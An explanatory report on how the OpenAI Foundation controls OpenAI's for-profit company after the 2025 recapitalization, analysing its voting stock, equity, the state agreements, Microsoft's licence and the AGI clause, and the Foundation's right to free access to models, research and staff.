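# Nonprofit control of for-profit AI developers: access to models, intellectual property and staff

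## What is nonprofit control of an AI company, and why does access matter?

Nonprofit control of an AI company means that a charity, or a trust with a stated mission, has the power to choose the directors of a business that builds and sells AI models. The best-known case is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025, in a restructuring known as the recapitalization, it turned that subsidiary into a corporation with ordinary shares, OpenAI Group PBC (the company). The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), still controls the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a comparable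 power to a body it designed, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Such structures are meant to raise more money from investors than donors would give, while leaving final authority with a nonprofit bound to a mission. How much that authority matters depends partly on whether the nonprofit can see and use what the company builds.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, included in its charity-registration papers (OpenAI, 2017), establishes it as "a non-stock corporation". It has no shares, so nobody can sell the organisation or draw a dividend from it. A nonprofit must use whatever it holds for the purpose in its founding articles. OpenAI's articles rule out "the private gain of any person", a phrase central to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and other critics of the restructuring.

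Shareholders who think that directors are misusing a company's money can sue or sell their shares. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to act, so US states have their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, oversee charities. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit (the California agreement) records that the state's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a statute that also covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

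A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Its directors must weigh that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, and ordinarily they need not put the purpose first. Not For Private Gain, published while OpenAI's restructuring was still under negotiation, noted that directors of a Delaware PBC have no primary duty to a charitable mission unless the charter adds one. OpenAI's charter now adds one for safety and security issues, on which directors may consider only the mission. On pricing, lobbying or fundraising, they still balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Attorneys general also lack the general power to supervise PBCs that they have over charities, so most of their influence over OpenAI comes through the nonprofit that controls it.

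### Votes, equity and access

A nonprofit can have three kinds of hold on a company, and discussions of OpenAI often fail to distinguish them. Votes decide who appoints and removes the directors. Equity is a share of the company's value. Access is the use of the company's models, unpublished research, computing power and staff time.

Suppose a charity works on rare diseases and a company sells AI software that reads medical scans. The charity might hold a special share that only lets it appoint and dismiss the company's directors. It could dismiss the whole board, but its doctors would still pay list price for the software. Or it might own a quarter of the company in non-voting shares, which would gain value as the company grew but give the charity no say in who runs the company. Or the company might let the charity's doctors use the software for free and lend them two engineers. The charity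 would then have the technology until the contract ended, but no share of the profits and no vote.

Anthropic's trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors who fill a majority of the authorised board seats but carries no economic rights, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains from the company's share-offering documents. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have owned shares and run philanthropic programmes, with no more power over the company than a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Access can have separate terms even when a party owns shares. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, has a stake of roughly 27 percent with no end date, but its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030, or earlier if AGI is verified, as Fortune (2025) reported.

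In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and hold a significant shareholding in it, and that this would bring the nonprofit both technological and financial resources. Owning shares does bring financial resources, but it doesn't give even a large shareholder the right to use an unreleased model. A separate clause in the California agreement was needed to oblige the company to supply the Foundation with technology, staff and other resources free of charge.

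The Foundation needs access for two jobs, one of which is overseeing the company. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. It can use that power sensibly only if it knows what a model does before customers have it, which requires test results, incident reports, time with the model and people who can interpret what they find. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, gets some of this information because he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives what its directors receive. But management chooses what goes into board papers, while an overseer with access can look for information itself.

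The other job is running the charity's own programmes. The OpenAI Foundation's initial priorities include life sciences and "AI resilience" (technical work to limit the harms of AI). A grant-maker with billions could buy much of what it needs for these as an ordinary customer, but it could not easily buy access to the company's unreleased models, its unpublished research, or the attention of the engineers who did the work.

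The company has good reasons to be generous with the Foundation's programmes, since free computing power for disease research earns it goodwill. Checking on the company is more awkward, because the Foundation may want exactly the material that the company would rather keep to itself, and that material has no market price.

People also disagree about how much of the Foundation's job is to check the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that this leaves out the oversight commitments that the attorneys general had secured. The dispute matters because the access clause extends to what the Foundation "reasonably requires"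 for its mission, and a grant-maker reasonably requires much less than an overseer does.

### What the Foundation holds

The Foundation's votes come from Class N common stock, which it alone holds and which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic also has a "Class N" stock, but it carries no general voting rights and is mainly for business partners.) The Foundation also owns ordinary equity and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later if the share price rises far enough. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the equity stake as 26 percent when the recapitalization closed.

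The Foundation's votes and equity are in separate stock, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) raised this as a risk that investors should know about before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

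Their point holds for appointments but needs qualifying for removals. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* credited the Foundation with the sole power to appoint and remove directors, but the California agreement uses "sole" only for the power to appoint. Not For Private Gain read the company's charter and found that other shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the threshold counts all shares and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to back it. Without that stake, removing a director would be a good deal easier, although the Foundation would still fill the empty seat.

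Paragraph 7 of the California agreement adds a list of vetoes. As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its prior written approval to:

1. amend the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend the article of the charter that states the mission;
3. agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (in venture-backed companies, usually a merger or a sale of the business), or a sale of material assets of the company and its subsidiaries taken as a whole;
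4. issue more Class N shares;
5. create or issue other stock that carries a vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock, such as shares that the company issues in an acquisition;
6. change the charter or bylaws, through a merger or otherwise, in a way that would harm the Class N holder disproportionately.

These vetoes protect the company's basic structure but give the Foundation no say over cloud contracts, research budgets, prices or the choice of chief executive. Model releases fall to the Safety and Security Committee under separate provisions. One borderline case that matters for access is an exclusive licence of the company's technology to an outsider. Such a licence might have much the same effect as a sale, but it is unclear whether it would count as a sale of "material assets". The agreement refers to "definitive documents" for the details.

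The list also lasts only while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give that stock up. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. This gives the state time to react but not a veto. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the company aims to go public in 2027, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive the listing.

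Almost the same people sit on both boards. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from a year after the deal, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors therefore rests largely with those directors themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance.

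### The two state documents

Most of these rights appear in two documents from the end of October 2025. The California agreement is dated 27 October. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed it for Attorney General Rob Bonta. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit, though the signature block lists him as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a business entity in the OpenAI group. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the next day that her office had issued its Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement). Not For Private Gain counted twenty concessions across the two documents, and most paragraphs of one have a counterpart in the other.

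The documents followed a little over a year of review. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. In May 2025 OpenAI reversed this plan and said the nonprofit would stay in charge. The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings and Bonta prompted the reversal. In a letter that month, OpenAI mentioned talks with both offices, along with its own deliberation and advice from civic leaders. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final plan on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the signing.

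Each attorney general decided not to object to the deal, though writers on both sides often call this an approval. California's decision holds only if what OpenAI told the state was accurate, there was no material omission or later change, and the nonprofit's board consents. Bonta's office said it relied solely on OpenAI's information, including OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the terms were fair, but better evidence of what OpenAI promised.

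The contract has some force, since disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither party can end it without the other's written consent. But the parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The company is not a party in its own right, even though many of the paragraphs concern what it will do. The company's own obligation on access is in a separate contract with the Foundation, the Support and Services Agreement, which was still unpublished in September 2026.

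## Who owns OpenAI's technology, and what claim did its nonprofit have on it?

For its first three years, OpenAI's nonprofit needed no contract to get access to the technology because its own employees built it. In its application for tax exemption, the nonprofit said it would regularly release its research results and share its software under open-source licences. It also wrote that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. These intentions are compatible because the owner of open-source software licenses it to everyone on stated terms and can keep later work closed.

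Donors paid for the research. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The nonprofit spent $15.4 million on salaries and benefits in 2018, according to Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes charities' tax returns. The work those employees produced was a charitable asset.

### What moved in 2019

The nonprofit reported in its *2019 Form 990*, the public annual return that US charities file, that it created OpenAI, L.P. (the partnership) to quickly expand its investment in computing power and staff. A limited partnership has a general partner, who runs it, and limited partners, who contribute money or work and take a share of the profit. The nonprofit owned the entity that served as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners with capped returns, and anything above the cap went to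 the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote in its 2019 announcement that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at a time. Directors with a stake could not vote where the limited partners' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

According to OpenAI's *2020 Form 990*, the nonprofit licensed the intellectual property it had developed up to then exclusively to the partnership. In return, the nonprofit received a limited partner's interest, a financial stake separate from its controlling position as general partner.

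Under an exclusive licence, the owner keeps title but promises not to license anyone else and, unless it reserves the right, not to use the work itself. This licence also covered only what already existed. Later inventions by the partnership's employees would ordinarily belong to the partnership as their employer, so the nonprofit's own holdings stopped at roughly the generation of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion. By then, the nonprofit's only connection to the newest work was its control of the partnership, and on that ground it still listed GPT-3 among its own research accomplishments in its tax return.

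Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also began shifting most of its workforce to the for-profit arm after filing the papers for it in 2018. According to tax returns, the nonprofit's pay bill fell from $15.4 million in 2018 to about $616,000 in 2019, then rose to about $882,000 in 2020, when it had eleven employees. The 2019 figure would have covered roughly two weeks of pay at the 2018 rate, so either nearly everyone had left the nonprofit's payroll by the start of 2019 or the partnership bore their wages from then on. The 2020 return, as Civic Intelligence reproduces it, lists Sam Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the research director Ilya Sutskever as part-time at the nonprofit.

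The remaining nonprofit was mostly a small grant-maker. It spent $10.9 million on its programmes in 2020, and $10 million of that was a single grant to UBI Charitable, a charity in Oakland. The nonprofit had far too few staff to examine the partnership's models independently.

The licence's value is harder to establish than its scope. OpenAI told the tax authority that the partnership interest had "a value commensurate with the contribution". But the nonprofit controlled the partnership, so any figure for the licence would rest on an appraisal rather than a price paid by an outside buyer. At the end of 2020 the nonprofit's balance sheet listed investments and intangible assets at zero, and total assets of $21.4 million. This doesn't mean the research was worthless, because accounting rules generally treat research an organisation does for itself as an expense, not an asset. The nonprofit's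 recorded assets had fallen to $14.7 million by 2024, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. A year later Microsoft valued its 27 percent stake in OpenAI's for-profit business at about $135 billion.

In 2024, after Altman had confirmed that OpenAI was considering a new structure, AP wrote that the value of its intellectual property, and whether the nonprofit or the subsidiary owned it, could become important questions. Musk's lawsuit might have led to a ruling on the shift to a for-profit arm, but the jury found that he had sued too late.

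Under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit kept control through the general partner and required the partnership agreement to put the charitable purpose ahead of maximising profit. It also required any contract between the nonprofit and the partnership to be on arm's-length terms (the terms strangers would agree to) or on terms better for the nonprofit. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), three scholars of nonprofit law, read the structure as designed to protect the priority of the charitable purpose, and stressed that it needed continuing oversight by the board.

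The arm's-length condition is the closest these filings come to a rule on access, and it sets a minimum price without creating a right to anything. OpenAI's *2021 Form 990* reports that the nonprofit and the company shared $3.6 million of facilities, equipment or other assets and $0.2 million of employees that year, both at fair market value. The form's categories don't show which side supplied what. The promise that the company would supply the Foundation free of charge came only in 2025.

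### The carve-out for artificial general intelligence

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and signed a further agreement the next year. Its licence to OpenAI's technology was unusual because it stopped at AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had been reached. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* calls the clause a vague trigger that OpenAI alone could pull.

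Suppose OpenAI had built a system that wrote good software but that the board did not consider AGI. Microsoft could have used it in its products. If the board had then judged the next system to be AGI, Microsoft would have had no right to that one, however much it had invested.

The carve-out meant that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, would have no claim on an AGI, so a board with a duty to the mission could decide whether to sell it, withhold it or give it away. The nonprofit did not get its own copy of any technology, and an AGI would have belonged to the partnership, along with everything else built after 2019. The carve-out also gave the nonprofit bargaining power, because Microsoft's future rights depended on a decision that Microsoft did not make. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that industry observers had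 warned about this risk, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, played it down in public.

The value of the power to declare AGI depended on whether a board would ever have used it, and there are reasons to doubt that. Declaring AGI would have meant a fight with Microsoft, the investor that supplied OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft would also have kept its rights to any technology short of AGI, which could be extremely valuable. A history of the clause by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) includes a version that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. If that version governed the contract, the board could not have declared AGI based on its own view of what a system could do. It would have had to wait for the profit, and by then Microsoft would have had the use of the technology for years.

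Still, a right can matter without anyone exercising it. Microsoft evidently thought the clause worth removing, and negotiated its replacement in 2025.

### The plan to give up control

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with shares but no control, ending its only remaining connection to the technology. The nonprofit had licensed away its early research and transferred the researchers in 2019, and it had access to later models only because it controlled the partnership that made them. As a minority shareholder, it could have sold stock and paid for computing power, like any rich foundation, but it would have had no say in who used an unreleased model. The decision on AGI would presumably have passed to a board that the nonprofit did not choose.

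OpenAI (2025) defended the plan in an April 2025 court filing against Musk. It denied that it would "convert" from a nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise, because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the best-resourced in history. Musk's word was imprecise, since nobody proposed to turn the charity itself into a business. But even if both of OpenAI's points were true, they did not answer the critics' main objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control. A large endowment does not make up for that loss if the nonprofit's mission includes deciding how to deploy AGI.

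OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 but did not restore the 2019 arrangement, in which the nonprofit controlled the partnership's general partner and the partnership's first duty was to the mission. The nonprofit now elects the directors of a corporation, who must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on most matters. It also lost the power to decide when AGI had been reached, in a separate negotiation with Microsoft that finished at the same time as the recapitalization.

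### Microsoft's rights after October 2025

Microsoft (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October 2025, the day the Delaware statement became public, and OpenAI published the same terms. They divide the rights to OpenAI's intellectual property into parts that end on different dates.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032. They include models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement doesn't define. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems, last through 2030 or until a panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

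Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or for research count as research, so Microsoft loses its rights to them on the earlier date. Model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models do not count as research, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them. With the weights and the code, Microsoft can run a model on its own machines, which is most of what a commercial user needs, but a rival would need the confidential methods to train the next model.

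The announcement also made several smaller trades:

- Microsoft gave up any right to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its right of first refusal to supply computing power, while OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
- Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, limits on computing power apply to the resulting models.
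- OpenAI may release open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) if they meet certain capability criteria.

An independent expert panel must now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Computing describes this as moving the power to declare AGI from OpenAI's board to the panel, and adds that OpenAI and Microsoft set up the panel jointly, a detail missing from their own announcements. Under Microsoft's wording, however, OpenAI still makes the declaration and the panel then checks it. OpenAI therefore can no longer decide alone that AGI has been reached, but it can still choose not to declare it. The announcement refers only to "OpenAI", so it is unclear whether the Foundation's board or the company's board would make the declaration.

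Verification of an AGI would also have had much less effect under the October 2025 terms than under the old contract. It would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research methods and the revenue-sharing arrangement, but not its use of the models. The old contract had protected the nonprofit by excluding AGI from that use. Under the new terms, whoever controlled OpenAI could no longer keep an AGI out of Microsoft's products simply by recognising it as one, at least before the end of 2032.

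One can defend the exchange from the nonprofit's side. The old clause was vague, the board had not used it, and the same agreement included Microsoft's support for the recapitalization. The nonprofit gave up a strong right that it might never have dared to use, and kept control of a company that could raise money more easily. Whether or not it got enough in return, the 2025 terms left it with less power over the most advanced systems than it had previously held on paper.

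### The amendment of April 2026

The October terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it were unchanged, as Willison records. On 27 April they announced an amended agreement. The main terms now in force, according to Microsoft (2026), are these:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
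- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.
- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. They still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which the old exclusivity terms obstructed. It also reports that the AGI clause is gone. Willison inferred the same from the phrase about technology progress, though he qualified this with "as far as I can tell".

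They are right that reaching AGI can no longer stop the payments or end any exclusive right, since none remains. But the April announcement doesn't mention the research methods or the expert panel, and an amendment ordinarily leaves in place whatever it doesn't change. The more cautious reading is that Microsoft's access to the methods still ends after 2030 or once AGI is verified, and that the panel remains for that purpose only. The full contract might show otherwise.

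Microsoft reported in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026, that it extended its partnership with OpenAI in October 2025 and April 2026. It said it has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure", for integration into its own products, but did not say when each right ends.

The end of Microsoft's exclusivity may also help the Foundation. While Microsoft's rights were exclusive, OpenAI could not freely license its technology to others, and it might have been unclear whether a broad grant to the Foundation needed Microsoft's consent. The California agreement promised the Foundation access during that period, so the parties presumably had an answer, perhaps that a charity's use of the technology for its own mission did not compete with Microsoft's rights. The question now hardly arises for models and products.

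### Microsoft's licence beside the Foundation's access

Microsoft and the Foundation both have rights to use OpenAI's technology, though neither develops it. The table compares the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 and April 2026 with the Foundation's terms under the California agreement.

| | Microsoft's licence | The Foundation's access |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Building OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products | Pursuing the Foundation's mission |
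| Scope | Models and products, including weights and code; research methods for a shorter time; no consumer hardware | Technology, staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably requires |
| Commercial use | Yes, and not exclusive since April 2026 | Tied to the mission; any right to sell or license is unpublished |
| Price | Microsoft pays no revenue share and receives one from OpenAI through 2030, up to a cap | Free of charge |
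| Duration | Models and products through 2032; research methods through 2030 or until a verified AGI, unless the 2026 amendment changed this | The term of the Support and Services Agreement is unpublished |
| Who settles disputes | The expert panel, on whether OpenAI has reached AGI; the announcements name no forum for anything else | San Francisco's Superior Court, for disputes between the state and the Foundation; the procedure between the Foundation and the company is unpublished |

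On paper, the Foundation's terms are in some ways better than Microsoft's. They cover staff, which Microsoft's announced licence doesn't mention, and they cost nothing. The Foundation also appoints the directors of the company that must honour them, whereas Microsoft has to rely on its contract.

But Microsoft's terms are much easier to apply. Its lawyers can check whether something is a model weight or a research method and look up the date. If the Foundation asks for an unreleased model, people who may sit on both boards have to decide whether it "reasonably requires" one. Microsoft can also use its licence without asking for much, because it has rights to the weights and the code that runs them. The Foundation depends on the company to fulfil each request, unless the unpublished contract gives it more durable rights.

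The gap between Microsoft's rights and the Foundation's is widest for AGI, the subject of the old carve-out. If OpenAI declared AGI and a panel agreed, Microsoft would keep its rights to the resulting models through 2032, subject to the guardrails. The Foundation would have its safety powers and its votes, and could make a request under the Support and Services Agreement.

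## What does the 2025 agreement promise the OpenAI Foundation?

Any such request would rest on paragraph 13 of the California agreement, which adds two protections to the company's duty to supply what the Foundation "reasonably requires" free of charge. If the two sides can't agree on what that includes, the Foundation's board decides. The arrangement also can't end without the Foundation's written consent.

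Paragraph 13 describes the Support and Services Agreement, a contract that the Foundation and the company still had to write. That contract is unpublished, so paragraph 13 is the best guide to its contents, but the contract may add limits or a procedure for requests.

### What the Foundation can ask for

The company has to supply things only "to the extent that" the Foundation reasonably requires them to support its mission. This probably means that the Foundation must have a real use for what it asks for and must ask for a sensible amount, but needn't show that it has no other source. The company might argue that the Foundation doesn't require anything it could buy. But the list of things the Foundation may ask for includes the company's ordinary products, which anyone can pay to use, and listing them would be pointless on that reading.

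The access has a broader purpose than in OpenAI's earlier proposal. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit would have resources "to support programs that scale the benefits of AI". That would have covered free software for a clinic, but hardly an inquiry into whether one of the company's models was dangerous. Paragraph 13 provides access for the Foundation's whole mission, which the Foundation pursues partly by overseeing the company. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the write-up of an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-signed Not For Private Gain's statements, likewise treats the Support and Services Agreement as a source of resources, information and staff for oversight.

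Both sides must act "reasonably and with the intent of advancing the NFP's Mission" ("NFP" is the agreement's abbreviation for the nonprofit, now the Foundation). The company therefore gave up some of an ordinary supplier's freedom to bargain purely for itself, and would struggle to defend a refusal made only for commercial advantage. The requirement also limits the Foundation, which couldn't reasonably demand half the research department, for example.

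The list of what the Foundation may ask for has five parts:

- advanced research;
- intellectual property;
- products and platforms, including AI models, APIs (application programming interfaces, through which other software sends requests to a model) and related tools;
- "ongoing operational and programmatic support", which presumably means help with things like payroll, legal work and running grant programmes;
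- the company's employees.

The words "including but not limited to" come before the list, so the Foundation can ask for things that aren't on it. This could matter for staff, because the list refers to "employees of the PBC" and some of OpenAI's people may work for its subsidiaries. For example, the lawyer who signed for the nonprofit held his post at OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The open list makes it hard for the company to refuse the Foundation an engineer because a subsidiary employs them.

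It is less clear whether the clause entitles the Foundation to information. Not For Private Gain described it as giving the nonprofit access to information it needs for the mission, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* described it as a right to "certain information". But the clause requires the company to provide "services and resources", and its list of these doesn't mention test results, incident reports or internal correspondence. The company could argue that paragraph 13 is for the Foundation's own projects, and that information about the company comes through paragraph 10, which lets the chair of the Safety and Security Committee see what the company's directors see. The Foundation could reply that an incident report is a resource for an overseer. The list is not exhaustive, which favours the Foundation, but a contract written with oversight in mind would have named such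 records.

### Protecting the value of intellectual property

The list's only condition, in brackets after "intellectual property", is that any arrangements for access to advanced research and intellectual property must "be designed to preserve the value of the intellectual property" of whichever side owns it. The condition therefore also protects any intellectual property the Foundation owns.

The condition assumes that there will be an access arrangement and requires it to be carefully designed, but it doesn't entitle the company to refuse access. The company could insist on confidentiality agreements or on keeping the material on its own computers. It would have a strong argument for these precautions with trade secrets, which lose legal protection if their owner doesn't take reasonable steps to keep them secret.

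The scope of the condition is less clear. It applies to "advanced research and intellectual property", while models appear later in the list, under products and platforms. The Foundation could therefore argue that the condition doesn't cover using a model through an ordinary API. This seems right for a released model, since millions of customers have the same access and no secret is at risk. But model weights are intellectual property under any sensible reading, so the condition would cover a request for them.

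### Price, disputes and termination

"Without compensation" means the company can't charge the Foundation. In 2021 the nonprofit and the company still shared staff and facilities at fair market value. The Foundation bears some of the cost indirectly because it owns part of the company. At its original 26 percent stake, a programme that cost the company $100 million would cost the Foundation roughly $26 million through its shares, before tax. Other shareholders would bear the rest.

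The rule for disputes in paragraph 13 is unusually favourable to the Foundation. Its board's view of what is "reasonably required to adequately support" the mission "shall control", whereas normally a judge or an arbitrator would decide what is reasonable. The Foundation must still act reasonably, and a court might reject a decision that no sensible board could make. But the company would have to show much more than that its own view was also reasonable.

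This power belongs to the full board. The Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures on its own authority, but if it wants engineers and the company refuses, paragraph 13 leaves the decision to the full board, and most of the board's members also direct the company. Paragraph 13 has no rule on whether those directors should abstain.

The board's decision may not fully settle what access the Foundation gets, because it covers which "services and resources" the Foundation needs, while the condition about preserving value covers how access is designed. If the board decides that the Foundation needs certain research files and the company offers to show them only in a locked room, the company can say that it has accepted the decision and is only applying the condition. The Foundation can answer that files its scientists can't work with don't "adequately" support anything. The parties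 could have avoided this argument by stating which rule prevails.

The last sentence of paragraph 13 of the California agreement bars termination of "this agreement" without the Foundation's written consent. The phrase must mean the Support and Services Agreement, which covers access, because paragraph 27 separately deals with ending the California agreement and requires the attorney general's consent as well. The Foundation can therefore release the company from the Support and Services Agreement without the state's consent.

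Unlike the Foundation's control rights, its access under paragraph 13 doesn't depend on keeping the Class N stock. As the paragraph is worded, the Foundation would keep free access to the company's technology even if it gave up its power to appoint the company's directors, and the Foundation's board would still have the final say on what the Foundation needed. A buyer of the company would probably want to renegotiate these terms before paying.

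### How Delaware's terms compare

Paragraph 11 of the Delaware statement contains a matching commitment. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes it and California's paragraph 13 as requiring the company to provide personnel and resources at no cost under a Support and Services Agreement.

The Delaware Department of Justice's public summary lists the same kinds of research, technology, support and staff, but says only that the nonprofit "will have access" to them. It leaves out the "reasonably requires" test, the ban on charging, the condition about value, the board's power to decide and the bar on termination. These omissions are weak evidence that the full statement lacks those terms, because press releases often drop qualifications, and Not For Private Gain's description shows that the full statement contains at least the ban on charging.

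The summary also gives a reason for the access, which is that Jennings wanted the nonprofit to get fair treatment "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". The California agreement's representation about fairness covers only fairness from a financial point of view. Delaware's wording makes access part of what the nonprofit received in the recapitalization, so a company that withheld access would be denying the nonprofit part of what it was given in that deal.

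### What the wording leaves open

Several practical matters are missing from paragraph 13, and the Support and Services Agreement may or may not deal with them.

- **Computing power.** The list doesn't mention it. Access to a model must include enough computing power to run it, or the access would be useless. If the Foundation wanted to train a model of its own, it would have to argue that computing power is one of the "resources" it requires.
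- **Amounts.** There is no budget, number of staff or minimum level of support. A company that lent one engineer for a month and a company that lent fifty for a year could both claim to comply.
- **Timing.** The company has no deadline for answering a request or delivering what it agrees to. The board's power to decide begins when the two sides "are unable to reach agreement", but there is no test for when talks have failed.
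- **Grantees.** The company must provide resources to the Foundation. A grant-maker does most of its work through other organisations, so it could say that supporting its mission includes supporting them. But a university laboratory has its own interests and wants to publish, and the company never promised it anything. The Foundation has a fair claim to use the company's products on a grantee's behalf, and a much weaker one to pass on unpublished research.
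- **New work.** Paragraph 13 doesn't settle who owns an invention that the Foundation makes with the company's tools or borrowed engineers.

### A request for an unreleased model

Suppose the company plans to release a new model in two months. The Foundation's AI-resilience staff want to know whether the model would help someone make a dangerous virus. They ask for access to it now and for help from three of the company's engineers for six weeks. The company refuses because the model's abilities are secret and the engineers know how the company trained it.

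The request easily fits the mission, and paragraph 13 lists both models and employees. The company might say that the Foundation doesn't need its own tests because the company's safety staff have already run them. That is a weak answer if the Foundation is overseeing the company, since an overseer needs independent evidence. The company's results might be enough, though, if the Foundation only wants background for a grant programme.

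The request for engineers is more negotiable. Three people for six weeks is eighteen person-weeks, a small amount for a company with thousands of employees. Lending them could still be disruptive if only a handful of people know how to run the model without its usual safeguards, and the company could reasonably offer two engineers or different dates. If the talks failed, the board's decision on the number would stand.

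Secrecy is the company's best argument against giving access, but it doesn't justify an outright refusal. An unreleased model probably counts as intellectual property, so the company may insist that access preserve its value. It could keep the weights on its own servers, require testers to sign confidentiality agreements and check their report for trade secrets before publication, but it couldn't fairly use that check to remove embarrassing results. The company has also accepted that others may know its secrets by giving Microsoft rights to its research methods. Microsoft paid heavily for its position, and each additional person who knows a secret adds some risk, but these are reasons to set conditions rather than refuse access.

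The mission-only rule for safety and security issues, in paragraph 8, also weakens the refusal, because whether a model could help to make a biological weapon is such an issue. If the refusal reached the company's directors, they couldn't consider lost sales from a leak, but they could consider the risk of theft, because a stolen model might itself be dangerous. The company would therefore do better to argue from security than from commercial value.

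Now suppose the company gives way but offers only the version that customers will get, which refuses questions about dangerous viruses. The testers need a version without those refusals to find out what information the model can provide. The company could argue that the restriction is part of a careful design. The Foundation's reading is stronger here, because the board decides what would adequately support the mission, and that power would mean little if the company could satisfy every request with something unusable. If the dispute were over whose computers the tests ran on, the company's reading would be stronger, because the condition about value deals directly with the design of access, and courts usually let a specific term prevail over a general one.

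The Foundation may run out of time even if its arguments are better. Testing takes six weeks, which leaves about two weeks for talks before the release, and the company can use those up without breaking any deadline. The Foundation's remedy would then be to have the Safety and Security Committee halt the release until the tests were finished, a power that doesn't depend on paragraph 13. The risk of a delayed release gives the company a much stronger reason to cooperate than the access clause alone.

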